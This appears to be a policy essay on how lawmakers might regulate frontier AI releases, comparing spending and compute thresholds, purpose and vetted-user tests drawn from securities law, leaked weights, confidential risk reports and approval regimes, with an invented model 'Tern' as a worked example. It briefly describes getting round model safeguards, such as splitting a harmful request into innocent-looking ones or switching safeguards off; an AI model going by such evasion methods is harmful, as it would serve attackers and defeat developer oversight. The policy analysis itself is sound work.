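Training computation is also hard to define. Developers often restart a failed run from an earlier point, and it is unclear whether the discarded computation counts. They also use models to write training material for other models, and lawmakers would have to decide whether that computation counts too. If a model keeps learning after release, its training may never end. Each state could answer these questions differently, and a developer could arrange its training to stay just below the threshold. A company's total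 spending is easier to measure, and splitting work between models does not reduce it.

Rules that cover the whole company also address dangers that no single release reveals. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the examples of an employee sabotaging safety systems and the theft of secret training methods. Like California's company-wide safety frameworks, their approach is closer to regular reporting than to a prospectus.

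A test based on spending can miss a small developer with a dangerous model. Spending is also a proxy for danger, and a worse one if a start-up can cheaply copy or improve what a large laboratory has built. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that rules for models and uses should keep some role. They also think regulation should first help officials understand the risks, and that it makes sense to start with the five to ten American companies at the frontier for that purpose.

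The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, takes up much of this. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the bill would require audits and assessments based on a company's revenue and resources. Large developers would publish a safety framework and pay for an annual audit of whether they follow it. According to amuseonx's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, only "very large" developers would also need a government-licensed organisation to judge whether the framework was good enough, including for models used inside the company. This assessment would fill a gap in the Illinois audit, which can confirm that a developer followed its framework even if the framework is poor.

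To count as a very large developer, a company must have both revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over three years. A start-up that had spent $12 billion but earned only $1 billion would avoid the stricter review, even though its models might be as capable as any other developer's. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test alone could cover it. The newsletter warns that too few organisations would qualify as assessors, so developers might wait months for a review. The bill would require Congress's audit office to check each year for such shortages and for conflicts of interest.

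*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) says the bill would also bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. In September the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought a combined AI bill could be ready for a vote in December. If Congress removed the state rules that require a public report for each new model and relied on company-wide frameworks instead, the public could learn more about how developers manage risk in general but less about each model they release.

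## Could purpose or professional-user thresholds sort frontier AI releases?

A brief search found no published proposal to apply the investment-purpose test to AI models, so the mapping below is an exercise rather than a summary of an existing scheme. The closest published work is *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which sorts access to models with hacking skills by how dangerous the skills are and who wants to use them.

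Securities law's purpose test exempts purchases made for use. Applied literally to AI, it would exempt nearly every release, because almost everyone who pays for a model wants to use it, much as the tenants of Co-op City wanted somewhere to live. Securities law can exempt these purchases because the danger it addresses comes from handing money to a promoter, whereas the danger from a model comes mostly from its use. A purpose test for AI would instead have to consider why the developer is releasing the model, why a particular user wants it, or what the model is meant to do.

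### Why the developer is releasing it

California's SB 53 already exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model. The developer's purpose is fairly easy to check because a real evaluation leaves evidence. The developer chooses testers who are good at finding faults, tells them what to look for, usually pays them, and gets a report at the end. If a company gives 300 firms access "for evaluation", charges them all, and has received only eleven reports after six months, a regulator can conclude from those facts that it is selling a product.

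Many early releases have mixed motives, though, as Project Glasswing did. A judge applying California's word "primary" would have to weigh those motives against each other. A sole-purpose rule, like the Swiss one for utility tokens, would be simpler to apply. It would not stop mixed releases, because a developer that also wanted revenue from its testers could publish a report and go ahead.

Testers may also keep using a model for other purposes after their testing ends. The SEC's 2026 guidance on tokens suggests one solution, because it uses the issuer's own description to determine whether the issuer has finished its promised work. A developer could likewise file a short test plan with an end date. The exemption would end on that date, or earlier if testers used the model for anything else.

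Even a perfect version of this test would decide only whether the developer must publish a document. It would not measure how dangerous the release is, because someone who steals a tester's password can do as much with the model as someone who steals a customer's.

### Why the user wants it

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher might need the answer, but so might someone who wants to alter a virus to escape the immune system. A filter based only on the question will either refuse the researcher or help the attacker. An attacker can also break a plainly harmful request into a series of innocent-looking ones.

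Asking applicants for their purpose does not help much, because they can easily lie. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests that a developer could review a statement of intended use from each applicant, as many universities do for research that others could misuse, and check identities as banks do. The statement would probably be most useful later, when the developer could compare it with what the applicant had done.

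Wybitul would rely on credentials instead. A system would classify each answer as the model produced it and withhold sensitive ones unless the user had passed the relevant check. In Wybitul's example, basic biology is open to all, gene-editing protocols require proof of identity, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. An identity check can cost less than $2. Wybitul estimates that even a crude system that required verification for every question about pathogens would inconvenience users in only 0.85% of queries. Nobody has yet tested the proposed classification methods for this purpose, and researchers in countries without equivalent certificates could lose access.

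A biosafety certificate shows that someone is qualified to handle viruses, but not what she intends to do with a model's answer. A purpose test that relies on such certificates therefore becomes an audience test, and it uses a proxy, as the SEC's wealth thresholds do.

For security work, a developer can apply a better test by asking for the computer owner's written consent. The owner's consent largely determines whether breaking in is a service or a crime, so a developer that has seen it can worry less about the tester's motives. But a tester with a genuine letter from one client could later try the same technique on a stranger's server. A model user's purpose can change with every request, whereas a share buyer's purpose matters mainly at the time of purchase.

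### What the model is for

The European Union's test for high-risk AI systems depends on a description that the supplier can easily rewrite, and it does not suit general-purpose models, which are designed for many purposes. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) note in *Catastrophic Liability* that some of the danger may arise during training, before the model has any users. After release, customers may connect the model to new tools or retrain it for work the developer never considered.

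The intended use is more informative when the developer builds limits on use into the product. If a service accepts a company's code, returns a list of faults and does nothing else, its users can do less harm than people with free access to the underlying model. To check those limits, a regulator would have to try to make the service do other things, so a serious test of intended use would be a test of what the product can do.

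### Harm to people who agreed to nothing

Audience tests also fit AI badly because the person harmed may not be the user. In the Ralston Purina case, the Supreme Court asked whether buyers could fend for themselves, because they were the people who stood to lose. A rich investor who ignores the risks of a start-up loses her own money. But if an employee of a vetted security firm uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers, the patients suffer. The firm's expertise does not protect them and might make the attack worse, since a skilled person can do more harm with the same model.

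Even a small share of bad users matters. If a developer admits 200 vetted organisations with 50 users each, and one user in 20,000 misuses the model or lets a thief into her account each year, the chance of at least one such case in a year is about 39%. One reckless buyer among 10,000 shareholders would hardly affect anybody else, but one person misusing a powerful model could injure thousands. If the developer opened the same model to ten million people, it should expect about 500 cases a year at that rate, and probably more because nobody would have vetted the users. Vetting therefore greatly reduces the risk in this example, but third parties still bear the remaining risk.

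Defenders of vetting can answer that it is meant to hold users accountable, not to show that they accept the risk. Governments license people who handle explosives and dangerous pathogens without supposing that a licence holder can consent on behalf of the neighbours. The licence connects a dangerous thing with a named person, who must keep records and has something to lose. Wybitul similarly values identity checks because they leave a trail for investigators and may deter misuse.

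This is a good answer, but it means the vetting must check identity, computer security, record-keeping and lawful authority instead of wealth. Accountability also requires someone to pay for harm. Kierans and colleagues point out that nuclear operators are liable for harm caused by third parties if the operators' security was inadequate, and they think AI companies should keep similar responsibility. But American law caps nuclear liability at the insurance available to the industry, so victims of the worst accidents might not recover all their losses.

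The comparison with dangerous goods is also imperfect because copying an exploit leaves the original in place, so the copying would not show up in a stock count as a missing crate of explosives would.

Accountability justifies limiting who may use a model, but not withholding information about it from everyone else. In a private share sale, one audience test can decide both who may buy and who must be informed, because the buyers are also the people at risk. The people at risk from an AI model are often not its users, so even a release limited to professionals needs a document that outsiders can read, though it may differ from the one for a public release.

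### Hosted models and downloadable weights

A developer can usually monitor users and cut off those who misbehave only if it runs the model on computers it controls. Shevlane (2022) called this arrangement "structured access", in which people can use an AI system but cannot easily modify or copy it. Shevlane thought it worked best through a cloud service, which gives the developer more control than software running on the user's own machine.

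Vetting achieves much less when the developer hands over the weights. Meta announced the language model LLaMA in February 2023 and distributed its weights under restrictive terms. According to *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), users broke those terms within a week by posting the weights on several websites.

Leaked weights pose a harsher version of the resale problem in the Telegram case. A person who leaks weights doesn't have to find a buyer, as Telegram's private buyers did, and she keeps her own copy. A compulsory holding period like the one for privately placed shares would not work either. An early sale of those shares usually has to get past a broker or the company's share register, but a file can be copied without going through anyone else.

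A regulator should therefore treat the release of a dangerous model's weights, except inside a secure facility, as a release to the whole world. The developer would have to publish its report first and describe what the model could do without its safeguards. Weaker models do not need this treatment. *Asymmetry by Design* favours open release for low-risk abilities because open release lets many people build defensive tools. It also recommends promoting access when open models can already do as much, since restricting one more model then protects few people.

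### Reports that could help an attacker

Readers can seldom use a prospectus to harm other people, but a full account of how a model broke into a power company's network could help someone repeat the attack. Developers therefore need to write two versions of a risk report. The public version could state which dangers the testers looked for, how serious the results were, who did the tests, what safeguards the developer uses and what kind of information it has withheld. The confidential version would add the exploits, the requests that got past the safeguards, and enough detail for an expert to repeat the tests.

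Someone competent has to check the confidential version. In *Trust but Verify*, a guide to implementing SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) say the law trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, but gives public bodies the power to verify their claims. They think California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

The federal government has taken secrecy further. The June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the director of the National Security Agency use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

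The White House had still not published the detailed framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, Conner (2026) still asked in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* which models the framework covered and who had seen it.

Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* notes that the government does not use secret methods to approve medicines or test cars. The columnist is still fairly relaxed about the secrecy, arguing that reliable safety tests do not exist yet and that the review mainly gives officials a head start on new hacking abilities, which they would want to keep private anyway.

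There is more reason to hide exploits and individual test questions than the subjects of the test or the pass mark, because attackers could use the exploits and developers could train their models on the questions. A learner driver knows what the examiner will look for without knowing the route, and a developer could prepare for a model review in much the same way.

Confidential reports create a risk by putting valuable secrets in one place. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that federal systems holding sensitive model details and cyber-threat data could become a target for attackers. Officials could reduce the risk by inspecting the most dangerous material at the developer's offices instead of collecting copies.

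### Small developers

In *AI Model Facts*, an article for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Perault argues that disclosure rules burden start-ups most. Developers face penalties for errors, so they need lawyers and other staff to check every statement. Large companies already have these staff, but a start-up may have none. Andreessen Horowitz profits when start-ups do well, so it has an interest in this argument, but securities regulators accept much the same argument when they apply lighter rules to small share offerings.

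If testing a model's hacking skills and reporting the results cost $2 million, for instance, it would add 1.4% to the cost of a $139 million training run but 1,000% to the cost of a $200,000 run. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) expects that a threshold based on computing power would avoid most of this problem by exempting developers with small training runs.

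Perault would require only a short fact sheet from companies that build base models, which others adapt. It could give the model's release date, supported languages and training data cutoff, and perhaps its scores on standard benchmarks. This is close to what California already asks of smaller frontier developers. The sheet would help customers choose a model but give bystanders almost no information about its dangers. A cheap screening test could help decide which developers must do more. Those whose models showed no dangerous skill would publish the fact sheet, and the rest would have to pay for full tests, perhaps with public help if they were small.

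Perault also doubts that many disclosure rules would survive in court. The First Amendment generally allows the government to require companies to disclose commercial facts that are uncontroversial and not too burdensome to produce. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, a federal appeals court objected to a California law that required online businesses to give their views on how their services might expose children to harm. According to Perault, the court applied the same limits to reports that only officials would see.

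A developer could make a similar complaint about having to predict catastrophes. It would have a weaker case against reporting that its model broke into 12 of 50 test networks, because that is a fact. Lawmakers could therefore reduce the legal risk by requiring test results and leaving predictions voluntary, although the public would learn less about what the developer feared.

### Who is left out

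Restricted releases tend to favour large organisations. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the companies that have read the unpublished federal rules are large, and that the preview largely left out open-source developers. Open-source projects cannot easily prepare for the review because only their richest competitors have seen its standards.

*Asymmetry by Design* would give priority to defenders who can keep a dangerous model secure or whose work protects many other people. Its example of access to a potentially high-risk system excludes small businesses and the general public. Excluding them may be right for each model considered alone, but attackers can still steal a model, build one or use an open model slightly behind the frontier. If defenders have nothing comparable, they become steadily more exposed, which the paper calls an "offensive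 overhang".

Some organisations could benefit from a model without access to it. In one of the four sample schemes in *Asymmetry by Design*, a few operators control a very capable model and use it to test other organisations' defences. A rural hospital could receive a list of its security weaknesses without using the model itself, though it would still have to find someone to fix them.

Early users might also have too much influence over later access. *Proposal: The Glasswing Standard*, a forum post, suggests that a large majority of early users might have to approve a wider release. They would know the model's dangers better than most people, but they would also benefit from keeping it away from their competitors.

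### Approval instead of disclosure

An investor who reads bad news in a prospectus can decline to invest, but a hospital patient who reads an alarming report on an AI model still faces the same risk. This is the simplest argument for approval regulation, a form of merit regulation in which a company must prove that its product is safe before selling it.

*Certified Safe* (2024) compares the state of AI with the American medicine trade in 1937. That year, a company sold a liquid drug that it had tested for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity. More than 100 people died, and in 1938 Congress began requiring evidence of safety before sale. A duty to disclose known dangers would not have prevented these deaths, because the company had never looked for any. A disclosure law for AI therefore has to require particular tests as well as honest reports.

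*Certified Safe* proposes a scheme modelled mainly on how aviation officials approve new aircraft. A developer would need permission before a training run above a large computing threshold. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release and the developer would plan experiments to show that the model met them. If the model passed, the developer could release it on stated conditions. Belfield proposes introducing a "release gate" more gradually. Companies would share their own test results, independent bodies would later test as well, and eventually regulators could refuse permission.

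The hard part is deciding what must be proved about a model. *Certified Safe* names several unsolved problems, including how to write requirements specific enough to test and how to design experiments that test them reliably. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, think regulators do not yet know enough to write detailed rules but are better able to judge whether a company's practices are adequate. The researchers recommend starting with broad principles and close supervision, then making the rules more specific. Disclosure suits the early stage because the reports would give officials evidence for later rules.

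Anthropic has proposed a compromise, a draft bill that would make developers test their models, publish the findings and let independent evaluators routinely review the models, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* explains that the government could also block a release, but only if there were an imminent threat of a catastrophe, defined much as in SB 53. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to order the block.

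Under this bill the government would have to prove that a model was dangerous, whereas under approval regulation the developer has to prove that it is safe. That difference could decide many cases, because nobody can yet measure the dangers well. Proving that a threat was imminent would be especially hard before anyone had used the model. Anthropic drafted the bill and would be subject to it, and the bill would override some state disclosure rules.

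CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI models* reports that in September a bipartisan group of US senators debated a power to block unsafe models, with companies able to challenge a decision in court, but had not moved forward by late October.

The executive branch has shown that it can stop a release without an approval law. The June order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence for AI models, but ten days later export restrictions interrupted access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, the Cato Institute complains that officials can impose such restrictions without publishing their reasons, and could use them against a company whose models they considered politically biased. An approval law could at least set criteria, deadlines and rights of appeal.

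Such a law would face constitutional challenges. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) treat limits on publishing a model or offering online access to it as an administrative "prior restraint", a restriction officials place on speech before it happens. American courts are generally hostile to prior restraints. However, Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, so developers could not be sure of winning.

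### One model, three designs

Consider an invented general-purpose model called Tern. Its developer runs it on its own servers and wants to offer it to customers. With its safeguards switched off, Tern writes working exploits for 60 out of 100 unfamiliar programs in an independent test, compared with 15 for the best downloadable model. With the safeguards on, it writes four. A lawmaker could choose between three rules for Tern:

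| Design | Who gets Tern without safeguards | What the developer files |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose only | Evaluators, and anyone who declares a defensive purpose | A statement that the release is for evaluation and defence; no public report |
| Vetted users only | 120 organisations that pass checks on identity, skill and security | A confidential notice listing the users; no public report |
| Capability and audience | Vetted defenders, including some individuals; everyone else gets the safeguarded version | A public summary and a confidential test file before the first customer gets access, with updates before each wider release |

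Under the purpose-only design, an extortion gang fills in the same form as an honest security firm and gets access the same day. The developer discovers the lie three weeks later, when the gang uses one of Tern's exploits against a port. Prosecutors could charge the gang with making a false statement if they could identify its members. An honest student who writes that she is just curious is denied access. By autumn the security firm is mostly using Tern to write its accounting software, and nobody has noticed that the exempt purpose has ended.

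When the developer admits only vetted users, the gang fails the identity check, but so does a volunteer who maintains free software used on millions of machines, because she has no company or professional accreditation. A hospital outside the scheme does not know that 120 organisations can now find holes in its software much faster, so it keeps installing updates once a quarter. A contractor at one vetted firm quietly sells three exploits, and one of the buyers breaks into the hospital. Six months later, the developer offers Tern to the public. It could do this without publishing anything if lawmakers had copied the exemption for private share sales but not the resale rules that stopped Telegram.

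The combined design starts with the test. Suppose the regulator requires a full report for any model that writes at least 40 exploits with its safeguards off. Tern is above that line, so the developer must file before any customer gets access. The hospital learns from the public summary that attacks may soon get faster, and starts updating every week. The volunteer gets supervised access because so many people depend on her work. The contractor could still steal exploits, but the developer's logs would help investigators trace them.

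This design can fail in other ways. A customer might connect Tern to better tools and raise its score to 80, or a rival might adjust its own model to score 39 on the day of the test. Someone might bypass the safeguards, which would give the public everything the vetted users have. If a downloadable model reaches 60 a year later, the restrictions on Tern will mostly burden people who obey them, and the regulator will have to raise the threshold quickly. The regulator also needs staff who can understand the confidential file. If they find the safeguards inadequate, they will need some power to delay the release, because a report alone would not stop it.

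The combined design still looks like the best of the three. Better tests and timely updates would fix many of its faults, but they would not stop the gang from lying about its purpose or warn a hospital that has no report.
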